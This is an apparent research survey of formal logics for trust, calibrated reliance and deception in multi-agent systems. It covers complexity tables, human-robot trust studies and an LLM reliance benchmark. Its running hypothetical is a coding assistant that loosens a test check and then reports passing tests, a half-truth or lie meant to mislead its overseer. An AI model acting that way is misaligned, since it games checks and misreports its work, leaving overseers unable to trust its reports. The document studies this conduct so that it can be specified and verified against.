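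This fragment takes surprisingly little computation to decide. The algorithm runs two copies of the system that produce the same observations, one of which avoids ψ, and looks for parts where the two give every sequence of observations the same probability. Checking whether two probabilistic automata accept every word with the same probability takes polynomial time, even though no algorithm can decide whether an automaton accepts some word with a probability that reaches a given threshold.

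### When the modeller supplies the relations

Logics with belief, desire and intention can be much easier to check than PRTL* because the modeller supplies the relations between worlds. La Torre and Parlato prove that checking is PSPACE-complete when these operators are added to CTL or the more expressive CTL*. An earlier polynomial-time algorithm required each world to have finitely many time points, which rules out systems that run forever.

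The algorithm combines all the worlds into one graph, whose nodes record the current state of every world. The robot that can fetch a beer or open the door has six worlds, four for belief and two for desire, with three states each. That gives 3⁶ = 729 combinations, before counting the automata that specify the relations. The running time is exponential in the number of worlds. For the CTL version, it is polynomial in the length of the formula and the size of these automata.

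The trust logic BT takes even less computation to check. Its trust relation is defined by comparing entries in the agents' local states, so a program can translate it into ordinary transitions. Drawel and colleagues add a specially labelled intermediate state between each pair of related states, then replace T(i, j, φ) with a CTL formula that uses these labels to refer to states two steps ahead. The translated model is less than three times as large as the original, and checking takes time proportional to the model's size times the formula's length.

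That result applies when the model's states are all listed. Engineers usually write a short program for each agent instead, and the number of combined states can be exponential in the size of the programs. Checking BT is PSPACE-complete for models described this way. Drawel and colleagues tested their tool on a protocol for buyers and sellers. The model grew from 5 reachable states with 3 agents to about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ with 66, and the largest check took 31 minutes. The model checker NuSMV represents large sets of states compactly, so it doesn't have to list them one by one.

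They also show that deciding whether at least one model satisfies a BT formula takes exponential time. Testing for such a model is a useful check on a logic itself. In BPICTL, for example, it would have shown that no model satisfies "the agent intends *p*".

### What a group of agents can bring about

In alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ means that the agents in group C have a strategy that guarantees φ whatever everyone else does. If the agents in C can see the whole state, a checker can work backwards from the goal in polynomial time, choosing an action for each state separately.

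Hidden information rules out this method. Suppose *h* should deploy if the tests pass and ask for a fix if they fail. Each case has a right action, but if she sees only the assistant's report and it is the same in both, her strategy must choose the same action in both. The checker therefore has to consider whole strategies. According to *Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic* (2023), the problem is in the class Δ₂ᵖ if agents have no memory, and undecidable if they have perfect recall. An algorithm can solve a Δ₂ᵖ problem in polynomial time if it can call a solver for NP problems, whose solutions are easy to verify.

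*Verification of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems with Forgetful Strategies* (Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues, 2024) adds probability to ATL. The more expressive version, PATL*, is undecidable even for one agent with perfect recall, so the paper studies agents without memory. If these agents choose their actions deterministically, the basic version, PATL, is no harder to check than ATL.

But sometimes they need to choose at random. In one example, two defenders each guard two zones of a forest but can cover only one at a time. If the attacker can tell which zones were uncovered, defenders who always act the same way in the same situation are easy to exploit. Similarly, an *h* with no memory may do better by checking reports at random than by following a fixed rule the assistant could learn. There are infinitely many random strategies, so an algorithm can't guess one and test it. Belardinelli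 and colleagues instead translate the question into a statement about real numbers, which an algorithm can decide in exponential time.

Even with "no memory", an agent's local state can contain a limited memory. For example, a modeller could give *h* a counter from 0 to 3 for the false reports she has caught. This makes the model larger, but the problem stays decidable.

### Costs compared

| Logic | Restriction | Cost of checking |
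|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and linear time | perfect recall | nonelementary |
| | perfect recall, no nesting between agents | PSPACE-complete |
| | the same, with past operators | EXPSPACE-complete |
| | no memory | PSPACE-complete |
| Probabilistic knowledge and branching time | no memory | P-complete |
| PRTL* | none | undecidable |
| BPRTL* | limited number of steps | PSPACE-hard, in exponential time |
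| PRTL₁* | one truster, no guards, no gradual change in trust | PSPACE-complete |
| PQRTL₁* | certainty about permanent facts | polynomial time |
| CTL or CTL* with belief, desire and intention | finite automata supply the relations | PSPACE-complete |
| BT (trust) | model lists every state | P-complete |
| | model consists of agent programs | PSPACE-complete |
| ATL | full information | P-complete |
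| | hidden information, no memory | Δ₂ᵖ |
| | hidden information, perfect recall | undecidable |
| PATL | hidden information, no memory, deterministic strategies | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |
| | hidden information, no memory, random strategies | in exponential time |
| PATL* | hidden information, no memory, deterministic strategies | PSPACE-complete |
| | hidden information, no memory, random strategies | open |

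The complexity results in different rows are not directly comparable, because the inputs differ. A PSPACE-complete check on a small model may be quicker than a polynomial-time check on a model with billions of states.

### What engineers can do instead

An engineer who wants to check a property outside the decidable cases has to give up part of the guarantee.

A checker can bound the horizon and examine every run up to, say, 20 steps. Any violation it finds is a real violation in the model, but if it finds none, one could still occur at step 21 or later. For an *h* whose vigilance fades over months, 20 reports may be too few. Huang and colleagues suggest limiting memory instead of time, because the problem becomes decidable if agents forget old observations in a suitable way. This assumption has some basis, since people remember recent experiences better than old ones.

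In **abstraction**, the engineer replaces the model with a simpler one that allows at least the same runs. If no run of the simpler model deploys untested code, no run of the original does either, though a counterexample found in the simpler model may be impossible in the original. The extra runs also give an agent more possibilities to consider, so it may know less in the simpler model than in the original. A proof that *h* will learn of a fault therefore carries over to the original, but an observer who never learns a secret in the simpler model may learn it in the original.

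**Statistical checking** estimates how often a property holds by simulating runs. It works even for PRTL* beliefs, because updating a belief along one finite run is simple arithmetic. If 3,000 independent runs contain no failure, an engineer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The simulation also needs a rule for every choice an agent makes, so it can't show that a property holds for every strategy.

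**Runtime monitoring.** A monitor checks only the run that actually happens, which avoids most of the computation but gives no guarantee in advance. *Runtime Verification* describes monitors that output "true" if every run that fits the observations so far satisfies the property, "false" if every such run violates it, and "?" otherwise. A monitor may output "?" for a long time. In one example, the observer always learns of an error eventually, but there is no limit on how long this can take. Given a model of the system, an engineer can use model checking beforehand to find out whether a monitor will detect every fault and whether it will do so within a fixed number of steps.

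## Can the logics describe calibrated reliance?

Calibrated reliance means relying on a system when, and only when, its actual reliability in the situation justifies it. To write this as a formula, someone has to decide how much reliability is enough.

Suppose a check takes *h* 5 minutes and always reveals whether the report is right, while relying on a wrong report loses her 100 minutes. If the report is right with probability r, relying on it loses her 100 × (1 − r) minutes on average. This is less than 5 when r is above 0.95, so she should rely on the report above that threshold and check it below. In general, the threshold is 1 − c/L, where c is the time a check takes and L is the time lost to an undetected error. If an error lost her 100,000 minutes, she should rely on the report only when r is above 0.99995.

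Suppose *h* believes that the report is right with probability 0.97, but the true probability is 0.90. She expects to lose 3 minutes by relying on it, so she relies. She actually loses 10 minutes on average, twice the time checking takes.

This formula forbids her mistake:

□(rely → P≥0.95(correct))

The formula means that whenever *h* relies, the report is right with probability at least 0.95. It contains no belief operator, so an ordinary probabilistic model checker can handle it, and the undecidability of PRTL* doesn't arise. A second formula, □(check → P≤0.95(correct)), forbids needless checks. Together they express "when, and only when", and allow either choice when the probability is exactly 0.95.

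These formulas leave out why *h* relied. Suppose the assistant's reports are right 97% of the time. An *h* who has kept a record of them satisfies the first formula, and so does an *h* who doubts every report but deploys because of a deadline. Adding □(rely → B_h≥0.95(correct)) excludes the doubter. Another formula describes whether *h* would notice a decline:

□(P<0.95(correct) → ◇B_h<0.95(correct))

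If the assistant's reliability falls below the threshold, *h* eventually stops believing that the assistant is reliable enough to meet it. An engineer would probably replace "eventually" with a limit, such as five reports. The model must also include a way for reliability to fall, such as an update by the vendor, because otherwise the formula is true whatever *h* believes.

### Judging reliance by results

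Experimenters usually define appropriate reliance as accepting an AI's recommendation when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. This definition counts a reasonable decision as a mistake if it happens to turn out badly. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that it also leads to contradictions. In some studies, people with an AI's advice did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they relied on it too little. Yet under the usual definition, most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which counts as relying too much.

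Guo and colleagues instead define a person's reliance level as the probability that she follows the AI when its recommendation differs from her own judgment. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker with the same information. They distinguish *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, from *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

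The same distinction applies to *h*'s choice between relying and checking. Suppose half of the assistant's reports concern small edits, and 99% of those are right, while the other half concern large rewrites, and 81% of those are right. Overall, 90% of the reports are right.

| What *h* does | Share of reports she relies on | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on small edits, checks rewrites | 50% | 3 |
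| Checks everything | 0% | 5 |
| Relies on a random half | 50% | 7.5 |
| Relies on everything | 100% | 10 |
| Relies on rewrites, checks small edits | 50% | 12 |

An *h* who relies on a random half has the right reliance level but loses 4.5 minutes per report compared with the best policy, all of it discrimination loss. The problem would not show up in her acceptance rate, and telling her to trust the assistant less would not address its cause. Guo and colleagues applied their method to three published experiments and found sources of loss that were missing from the original interpretations.

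The formula □(rely → P≥0.95(correct)) can capture discrimination because it applies to each state separately. If the model distinguishes small edits from rewrites, the formula allows *h* to rely on the edits only. If the model treats them alike, every report has a 0.90 probability of being correct, and the formula forbids *h* to rely on any of them. So the "actual reliability in the situation" depends on how finely the modeller describes the situation.

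A description can also be too detailed. By the time *h* reads a report, the tests already pass or fail. If the model's state includes that result, the probability that the report is correct is 1 or 0, and the formula reduces to □(rely → correct). The formula then requires that *h* never rely on a wrong report, even through bad luck, which is the definition that Guo and colleagues reject.

### Comparing belief with probability

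The formulas so far concern what *h* does. To describe whether her trust is calibrated, a formula has to compare her belief with the actual probability. PRTL* has operators for both, but each can only compare a number with a fixed threshold. As an illustration, a modeller could use a grid of thresholds and require, for each q in 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9:

B_h≥q(φ) ↔ P≥q(φ)

The test passes if belief and probability fall in the same interval of the grid. A belief of 0.62 matches a probability of 0.68 but not one of 0.71. This grid would miss *h*'s original mistake, because 0.97 and 0.90 both reach every threshold on it, so it needs 0.95 as well. Other mismatches don't affect her decision. If her belief is 0.2 and the probability is 0.6, she fails the test but is right to check. An engineer who cares only about this decision needs just the 0.95 threshold, but the finer grid is useful if the costs might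 change.

The test runs into a deeper difficulty in the trust game. After Alice invests and Bob has made up his mind, she believes with probability 3/8 that he will share. But in any single history he either will share or will keep the money, so the actual probability that he shares is 1 or 0. Her belief is too low if he will share, failing the test from 0.4 upwards, and too high if he will keep the money, failing at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Alice can't distinguish these histories, so she has the same belief in both, and no belief could pass in both. On a fine enough grid, every belief except complete certainty fails in every history.

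Calibration has to be judged over many cases, not one. A weather forecaster who says "30%" on a day when it rains can still be well calibrated, if it rains on about 30% of the days that get that forecast. Alice's belief should likewise be compared with what happens over many Bobs. Suppose half of them are investors.

| Bob's state of mind | Alice's probability | Actual frequency | Does he share? |
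|---|---|---|---|
| Investor who intends to share | 3/8 | 1/2 | yes |
| Investor who intends to keep | 1/8 | 0 | no |
| Opportunist | 1/2 | 1/2 | no |
| **Probability of sharing** | **3/8** | **1/2** | |

Alice's belief is now off by only 1/8, because she expects an investor to share three times in four, and an investor always shares after she invests. This result depends entirely on the assumed proportion of investors among the Bobs. If 3/8 of Bobs were investors, her belief would be exactly right, because her overestimate of how many Bobs are investors would cancel her underestimate of how often investors share. If only a tenth were investors, she would be too trusting by 0.275.

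Calibration therefore requires an objective distribution over the hidden types. In the published game, Huang and colleagues specify how likely Alice thinks each type is, but they calculate Bob's side separately for an investor and an opportunist without stating how common each is. The initial state could record the type, but all agents share the same prior over initial states, so Alice could not be wrong about how common each type is. The modeller needs to add a separate distribution that the agents don't automatically know.

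With such a distribution, calibration compares two averages over the histories that *h* can't tell apart, one weighted by her own probabilities and the other by the actual frequencies. PRTL*'s belief operator computes the first average. The second would probably need a new operator, because P covers only what can follow a single history. For a coding assistant, the frequencies would have to come from records of how often its reports were right on similar tasks.

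### Planning around a hidden level of trust

Roboticists have taken a more practical approach, in which the machine estimates a person's trust and plans accordingly. They usually model the interaction as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a probabilistic model in which the planner can't observe the whole state, so it keeps a probability distribution over possible states. Here the hidden part is the person's trust.

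*Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2022), for example, describes a planner that chooses routes for a car whose driver can take over at any time. The car may meet a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck. To model drivers' trust, Sheng and colleagues showed driving videos to 100 people online, who rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said whether they would have taken over. Another 22 people then used a driving simulator, half on a route planned with the trust model and half on a route planned without it. The first group generally gave more positive answers in a survey afterwards.

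In the example behind these routes, the car always handles incidents safely, though the driver doesn't know this, so every takeover is unnecessary and no amount of trust is too much. The experiment could show that planning around trust makes a drive more pleasant, but it could not detect overtrust.

Sheng and colleagues' planner maximizes a reward, and trust matters only because it affects takeovers. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) makes trust part of the requirement. It uses syntactically co-safe linear distribution temporal logic (scLDTL), which has two kinds of basic statement. *State predicates* describe the actual state, such as the car's position. *Belief predicates* describe the planner's probability distribution, such as "the driver's trust is at least 6 with probability above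 0.5". The logic has ○, U and ◇ but no □, and negation can apply only to basic statements, so a finite run is always enough to show that a formula is true.

One of their requirements is that the car visits junctions G, J and L in that order, that trust never falls too low, and that it is probably high on arrival at L. Their formula is:

¬low U ◇(G ∧ ◇(J ∧ ◇(L ∧ high)))

This formula places no limit on low trust. A statement of the form φ U ◇ψ is true as soon as ◇ψ is true, and if the car will ever complete the tour, ◇ψ is true at the start. The "until" is then satisfied immediately, and ¬low never has to hold. The published definition of "low" has a separate problem, since it requires the probability of the lowest trust level to be greater than 1. A version that matches the English, given a workable definition of "low", is:

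¬low U (G ∧ (¬low U (J ∧ (¬low U (L ∧ high)))))

Yu and colleagues tested their planner with 21 people in a driving simulator. Each person drove four routes, a trust-aware one and the shortest one for each of two requirements, and recorded changes in trust with buttons on the steering wheel. The planner had calculated that its routes would satisfy the requirements with probabilities of about 0.84 and 0.73. The requirements held for 18 and 17 of the 21 people, or 86% and 81%. Yu and colleagues say this validates the approach, but a sample of 21 is too small to confirm these probabilities precisely. With 18 successes, the true rate could plausibly be from about 65% to 95%.

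Across both requirements, the reported success rates were 85% for the trust-aware routes and 77.5% for the shortest ones, a difference of about three drives. (The 85% doesn't quite match the separate counts, since 35 out of 42 is 83%.) Average trust was 4.60 on the trust-aware routes and 4.39 on the others.

Belief predicates are a real advance for writing requirements about people, but "high" here is a belief of the *planner* about the driver's trust. It doesn't compare that trust with the car's reliability, so a planner could satisfy the requirement by making the driver trust an unreliable car. The logic can express a better requirement:

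(¬high ∨ reliable) U arrived

Until the car arrives, the driver's trust is probably high only on roads where the car is reliable. An engineer could define "reliable" as an ordinary state predicate, using the car's test record on each type of road.

### Can behaviour reveal trust?

All of these methods face the objection that nobody can observe trust and that it changes with use. A formula about *h*'s beliefs may then have no measurable connection to *h*.

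Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, provide evidence about how trust changes. They asked 51 people to supervise a simulated group of robots searching for 30 survivors. The participants could adjust how widely the robots spread out, and they reported changes in their trust in steps of 5 percentage points. Williams and colleagues fitted a model in which trust depends on its previous value and on the robots' recent performance, with different coefficients for better and worse performance than usual. They sorted the participants into three groups:

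- "Ambivalent" people (59.2%) had roughly symmetric responses.
- "Pessimistic" people (32.6%) were quick to lose trust and slow to regain it.
- "Optimistic" people (about 8%) were quick to gain trust and slow to lose it.

These labels are only approximate. In the pessimistic group's model, the coefficient for performance is negative, which taken literally means that better performance lowers the group's trust.

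Losing trust faster than one gains it also isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose *h* estimates the assistant's reliability as the share of its past reports that were right, currently 0.90. After n reports, one more correct report raises her estimate by 0.1/(n + 1), and one more wrong report lowers it by 0.9/(n + 1), so a failure should affect her estimate nine times as much as a success. A planner that treats every such asymmetry as irrational would push people towards overtrust.

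The results also show that trust can be unstable. Williams and colleagues fitted their models to each person's first session and tested them on the second. In the pessimistic and optimistic groups, a model of the whole group had a lower maximum error than models fitted to individuals. They think this is because people responded differently in the two sessions, so the individual models had learned details that no longer applied. A single model for everyone had the largest maximum error. This partly supports the objection, since a precise model of *h* from last week may mislead an engineer today. But it also suggests that knowing what kind of truster *h* is can be useful.

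The usual reply to the objection is that planners can estimate trust from behaviour. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) describes a robot that collects objects from shelves while a person watches. The robot can try to pick up an object or ask for help, and the person can interrupt an attempt. The model assumes that trust is either high or low and uses 33 people's actions to estimate how it changes.

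The estimates are mostly plausible. When the robot attempted a difficult object, people let it continue 94% of the time if their trust was high and 43% if it was low. If the robot failed at an easy task, high trust became low with probability 0.71, compared with 0.33 for a difficult task. Completing a difficult task restored low trust with probability 0.64, but completing an easy one didn't restore it.

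Mangalindan and colleagues then compared the hidden state with trust ratings from 0 to 10 that participants had given at intervals. The model had not used these ratings. The median estimated probability of high trust rose with the rating, which is good evidence that the hidden state is related to trust. The evidence is weakest for people who distrust the robot, because nobody gave a rating below 3 and some of the probabilities estimated for low trust are very uncertain, with a standard error as large as 0.56.

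In a second experiment, with 18 people, the robot asked for help with difficult objects unless it estimated at least a 73% probability that the person's trust was high. The median score was 84, compared with 69 for a robot that ignored trust and never asked. But this result doesn't show that the robot calibrated anyone's reliance. A successful attempt earned 3 points, a failure lost 4 and an interruption earned nothing, so letting the robot continue raised the expected score whenever its chance of success was above 4/7, or about 57%. Its actual chance was 75% on difficult objects. Unless people could see that a particular attempt was going wrong, every interruption was therefore a mistake, and more trust could only raise the expected score.

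A planner can also treat trust as known. In *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong, 2025), a self-driving car signals its intentions to another driver by edging forward. The driver's trust θ is the weight she gives to the signal, so her new belief is (1 − θ) times her old belief plus θ times the belief given by Bayes' rule. Peng and colleagues prove that below a certain level of trust, no signal can change what the driver does. A similar threshold would apply to warnings about the coding assistant. Suppose *h* is 97% sure of a report, and by Bayes' rule a warning should reduce this to 60%. She will check only if θ is above 0.02/0.37, or about 0.05. Peng and colleagues tested their method only in simulation. They also assume that θ is known and constant, so the method doesn't answer the objection.

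The objection is stronger against formulas about belief than against formulas about reliance. The formula □(rely → P≥0.95(correct)) involves only what *h* does and how often the reports are right, and an engineer can record both. Estimates of belief from behaviour seem good enough to predict when someone will intervene, but they are less suitable for verifying that someone's confidence is 0.97 rather than 0.90, because many different beliefs lead to the same action. The most direct way to find out whether *h* would stop relying on the assistant if it got worse is to make it worse in a controlled test and observe what *h* does.

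### Monitoring the gap between trust and reliability

In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) did something close to this by building a chatbot that continuously compares an estimate of the user's trust with an estimate of its own trustworthiness, both between 0 and 1. If the difference exceeds a threshold in either direction, it displays a warning or changes its behaviour. Fifteen people used the chatbot for tasks in hiring, finance or law, in 144 recorded steps overall. A hidden experimenter inserted faults into some answers and entered the evidence from which the chatbot calculated its trustworthiness.

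The system lowered its own score for a fault or other degradation 25 times. In 16 of these cases, the estimate of the user's trust didn't change, even after the user had seen and rated the answer. Either people often failed to notice that the chatbot had got worse, or they noticed but the estimate was too insensitive to reflect it. It isn't possible to tell which from the study. Whether the user accepted the answer also had a weight of about 85% in the "trust" estimate, so the estimate was closer to a measure of reliance than of trust.

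Several other results came from the design of the system. Every session began in "under-trust" because the chatbot's initial trustworthiness was set to 0.925, its language model's score on a general knowledge test, while users' initial trust averaged 0.658. But a user can be unsure whether a chatbot can analyse employment contracts without underestimating its score on that test. Ding and colleagues conclude that the starting value should come from evidence about the task. The trust game led to the same requirement, because a belief is calibrated only relative to a frequency in some population of cases, and the modeller has to choose the right population.

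Ding and colleagues set the threshold at a difference of 0.08 in hiring, 0.07 in finance and 0.06 in law, where they considered the risk greatest. They meant the stricter threshold to trigger more interventions in law, but law had the fewest because the differences there were smaller. None of these thresholds is based on the costs of checking and of errors. An *h* who believes 0.97 when the truth is 0.90 would count as well calibrated in hiring, though she relies when she should check. An *h* who believes 0.8 when the truth is 0.5 would trigger a warning, though with her costs she should check at either value.

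A warning alone left estimated trust unchanged on 21 of 26 steps with over-trust. In all six cases of over-trust where the answer was corrected, the gap between estimated trust and the chatbot's score narrowed, but because the score rose, not because users became more careful. The experimenter also chose when to intervene, so these comparisons can't establish causation. Ding and colleagues' main recommendation is to compare the evidence behind the two estimates, because the difference alone isn't enough to identify which one is wrong.

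### When the truster is a language model

AI systems increasingly rely on one another and on people, so the truster may be a language model. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tests how seven models decide when to rely on, check or help imperfect partners in 324 invented scenarios. Each scenario specifies the partner's probability of success and the cost of each action. These probabilities supply the objective distribution that the trust game lacks, so Chu and Huang can define calibrated reliance as choosing the action with the lowest expected total cost.

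Each scenario has three decisions in a row, which makes the 0.95 threshold inadequate. Suppose *h* will receive ten reports from a new assistant that is either always right (probability 0.96) or always wrong, and that unless she checks, she won't discover an error until the end. Any single report is right with probability 0.96, so by the threshold she should rely on it. But relying on all ten has an expected cost of 40. If she checks the first report, she learns which kind of assistant she has, and her expected cost is 5 + 0.04 × 9 × 5 = 6.8. A requirement for repeated interactions must therefore account for what *h* can learn from a check, as well as the chance that the current report is right.

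The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, made the best choice in 99.0% of its decisions and got all three decisions right in 96.9% of scenarios. The weakest, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, made the best choice in 80.9% of its decisions. The 99.0% and 80.9% figures weight the 74 task types equally.

The models often paid for unnecessary tests. In 32 scenarios where testing a partner beforehand wasn't worth the fee, Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Across all seven models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests could not have reduced later costs. In one scenario, six of the models paid 0.30 for a test that saved 0.046.

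Sonnet and Haiku were also poor at learning from ordinary work. In 15 scenarios, the best first move had a slightly worse immediate payoff but revealed how good the partner was. Sol chose it every time, Sonnet once and Haiku never. Yet in seven comparable cases where an explicit audit gave the same information, Sonnet bought the audit every time. A high rate of checking is therefore no better a sign of calibration than a high rate of acceptance.

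In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities that an ideal reasoner would have calculated from the evidence, in effect calibrating the models' beliefs by hand. Each model made only one fewer error overall. Haiku corrected six of its eight errors but made five new ones, and GPT-6 Luna corrected four of six but made three new ones. An agent can therefore be given the right probabilities and still rely at the wrong times, so a specification that only requires belief to match probability would not guarantee calibrated reliance. The specification also needs a formula about what the agent does.

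## Can the logics define lying and deception?

An engineer who wants to verify that the coding assistant never deceives *h* first needs a definition of deception. The honesty requirement used so far, □(Say_ah p → B_a p), is not enough. The assistant would still satisfy it if it loosened a check and then truthfully reported that the tests pass, although *h* may conclude that the program works. The requirement also does not distinguish a lie from an unfounded guess, since the assistant doesn't believe *p* in either case.

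### What philosophers require

*The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (Heidenreich, 2016) collects the conditions that most philosophers accept and tests formal definitions against them. On this view, a speaker lies by telling a hearer something the speaker believes to be false, intending the hearer to believe it. The statement needn't be false, and the hearer needn't believe it. An estate agent who praises a wooden floor that he thinks is poor has lied, even if the buyer is a carpenter who sees at once that the floor is bad. But if he wrongly believes that the flat was recently renovated, he doesn't lie by saying so.

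Deceiving, like lying, requires an addressee, disbelief and an intention to deceive. Unlike lying, it has to succeed, so the agent did not deceive the carpenter. It also requires evidence instead of a statement. An agent who dresses like an experienced professional can deceive a buyer without saying anything, provided the buyer relies on the agent's appearance. If the buyer believes the agent is experienced only because a friend said so, the agent has not deceived the buyer by dressing that way.

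Heidenreich finds one modal definition of lying that meets all the conditions, from a 2010 paper by Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, but no such definition of deception. Barry O'Neill's definition of deception, for example, requires only that the speaker disbelieves *p* and intends the hearer to believe it, and that the hearer does believe it. So if a colleague wrongly tells *h* that the tests pass and she believes it, the assistant counts as deceiving her merely because it disbelieves this and wants her to believe it. Other definitions leave out the intention, or require a statement and so exclude the case of the agent's clothes.

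### Lies, bullshit, silence and half-truths

Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, extend their earlier work to several kinds of dishonesty. Their logic has operators for belief, intention and communication. In the table, *p* means the tests pass and *q* means the assistant has loosened a check.

| Act | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere report | Say_ah p ∧ B_a p | The assistant's record shows a pass, and it reports one. |
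| Lie | Say_ah p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_h p | Its record shows a failure, but it reports a pass so that *h* will believe it. |
| Bullshit | Say_ah p ∧ ¬B_a p ∧ ¬B_a ¬p | It reports a pass without having run the tests. |
| Withheld information | ¬Say_ah q ∧ B_a q ∧ I_a ¬B_h q | It keeps quiet about the loosened check so that *h* won't find out. |

"Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. The speaker need not intend to be believed. A consultant paid by the hour, for example, may not care whether his client accepts the advice. If the speaker does intend the hearer to believe *p*, Sakama and colleagues call the speech intentional bullshit and add I_a B_h p to the formula.

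A half-truth needs a longer formula, because it depends on what the speaker expects the hearer to infer. Let *c* mean that the program works correctly:

Say_ah p ∧ B_a p ∧ I_a B_h p ∧ ¬B_a B_h c ∧ B_a B_h(p → c) ∧ B_a ¬c ∧ ¬Say_ah ¬c ∧ I_a B_h c

In the first three parts, the assistant sincerely reports that the tests pass and wants *h* to believe it. The assistant doesn't think she already believes that the program works, but thinks she accepts that if the tests pass, the program works. It believes that the program doesn't work, doesn't tell her so, and intends her to believe that it works. The loosened check fits this description exactly, and the assistant satisfies □(Say_ah p → B_a p) throughout.

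The formulas imply that if the assistant says *p* and intends *h* to believe it, the statement is exactly one of sincere, a lie or intentional bullshit. They also imply that the conjunction of a lie and a sincere claim is a lie. The reverse doesn't hold, so an engineer who learns that "the tests pass and the formatting is clean" was a lie still has to find out which part the assistant disbelieved.

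Other consequences are harder to accept. A lying agent always believes that it is lying, because it has full access to its own beliefs, intentions and statements. The logic doesn't allow an agent to say both *p* and ¬*p*, so it cannot represent an agent that writes in a report's summary that all tests pass but lists a failure in the details. Saying *p* also implies saying everything that follows from *p*, so anyone who lies that *p* also sincerely says "*p* or the sky is blue".

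Heidenreich's conditions may also be too narrow about what a liar intends. Sakama and colleagues discuss a crime boss who knows that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent and tells him that there are no informants in the organization. The boss can't expect the agent to believe this, but he wants the agent to think that the boss believes it. Sakama and colleagues therefore replace I_a B_h p with I_a B_h B_a p in their second definition of lying. The assistant could lie in the same way to an *h* who has already seen the tests fail, so that she blames its records and not its honesty. Heidenreich criticizes O'Neill's definition of lying for using this second kind of intention, but the boss does seem to be lying.

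Sakama and colleagues also rank the four kinds of dishonesty. An agent should lie only if bullshit won't achieve its aim, bullshit only if silence won't, and stay silent only if a half-truth won't. Their reasons are partly moral and partly that a smaller deviation from the truth is harder to detect and brings a lighter punishment. For *h*, that second reason counts against the ranking. A developer who penalizes only lies may get an assistant that tells half-truths instead, and she will still deploy the same broken program.

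None of these formulas requires success. To define deception, Sakama and colleagues add a causal connective, ⇒, where φ ⇒ ψ means that φ is true and brings about ψ. Deception by lying is then

(Say_ah p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_h p) ⇒ B_h p

and there are parallel formulas for the other three kinds. These come closer to the philosophers' conditions than the definitions in Heidenreich's review, since they include success and one of them needs no statement. But they omit the falsity of what the hearer comes to believe. Suppose the assistant's record shows an old failure that a later edit has fixed. It reports a pass, intending to mislead *h*, and she believes it. By the formula it has deceived her about *p*, though her belief about *p* is now true. What she has wrong is the assistant's own belief. Adding ¬p to the formula would correct this.

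### A lie as a change to the hearer's possible worlds

The causal connective expresses that the hearer changes her mind, but not how. Van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, treats a lie as an operation that turns one possible-worlds model into another. He leaves out the speaker's intention and distinguishes three kinds of announcement by what the speaker believes beforehand. A truthful announcement of *p* requires B_a p, a lie requires B_a ¬p, and a bluff requires that the speaker hold neither belief.

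All three change the hearer's beliefs in the same way. At every state, she stops considering possible any state in which the speaker doesn't believe what it said. The speaker's beliefs about *p* don't change. In the earlier two-state model, only the assistant can tell u, where the tests pass, from v, where they fail. Suppose the actual state is v, and the assistant says the tests pass.

| State | *h* considers possible before | *h* considers possible after | The assistant considers possible |
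|---|---|---|---|
| u (tests pass) | u, v | u | u |
| v (tests fail) | u, v | u | v |

At v, *h* now believes *p* and believes that the assistant believes *p*. The assistant still believes ¬*p* and believes that *h* believes *p*, so it thinks the lie has worked. The update produces a result that was only stipulated in the first section, namely that an *h* who takes a report at face value considers only u possible.

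Van Ditmarsch shows that we cannot simplify this by having an outside voice announce to everyone that the assistant believes *p*. The announcement would change the assistant's beliefs too. It would rule out v, the only state the assistant considers possible, and the assistant would then believe everything, including its own lie.

The update gives a different result if the assistant's records can be wrong. In the four-state model, the tests pass at w1 and w4, and the record shows a pass at w1 and w2. If *h* considers all four states possible before the report, she keeps only w1 and w2 after it, because those are the states where the assistant believes *p*. She then thinks the assistant is sincere but doubts its records, like the careful *h* from earlier. For a lie to succeed completely, the hearer must therefore trust the speaker's competence as well as its sincerity.

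### Hearers who already believe the opposite

Suppose that *h* wrongly or rightly believes the tests fail, and considers only v possible. The assistant says that they pass. Van Ditmarsch describes three kinds of hearer:

| Hearer | Response to a report that contradicts her beliefs | What *h* believes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | accepts it and gives up nothing | everything, including contradictions |
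| Sceptical | ignores it | the tests fail |
| Revising | accepts it and gives up whatever conflicts with it | the tests pass |

The assistant doesn't believe *p* in v, so the credulous hearer eliminates v and has no states left. In *On the Logic of Lying*, van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues prove that, for announcements by an outside speaker, this happens exactly when the hearer already believed the opposite of what was announced. They compare it to Hannah Arendt's warning that constant lying in politics destroys people's ability to tell truth from falsehood. The revising hearer avoids running out of states by ranking them by plausibility.

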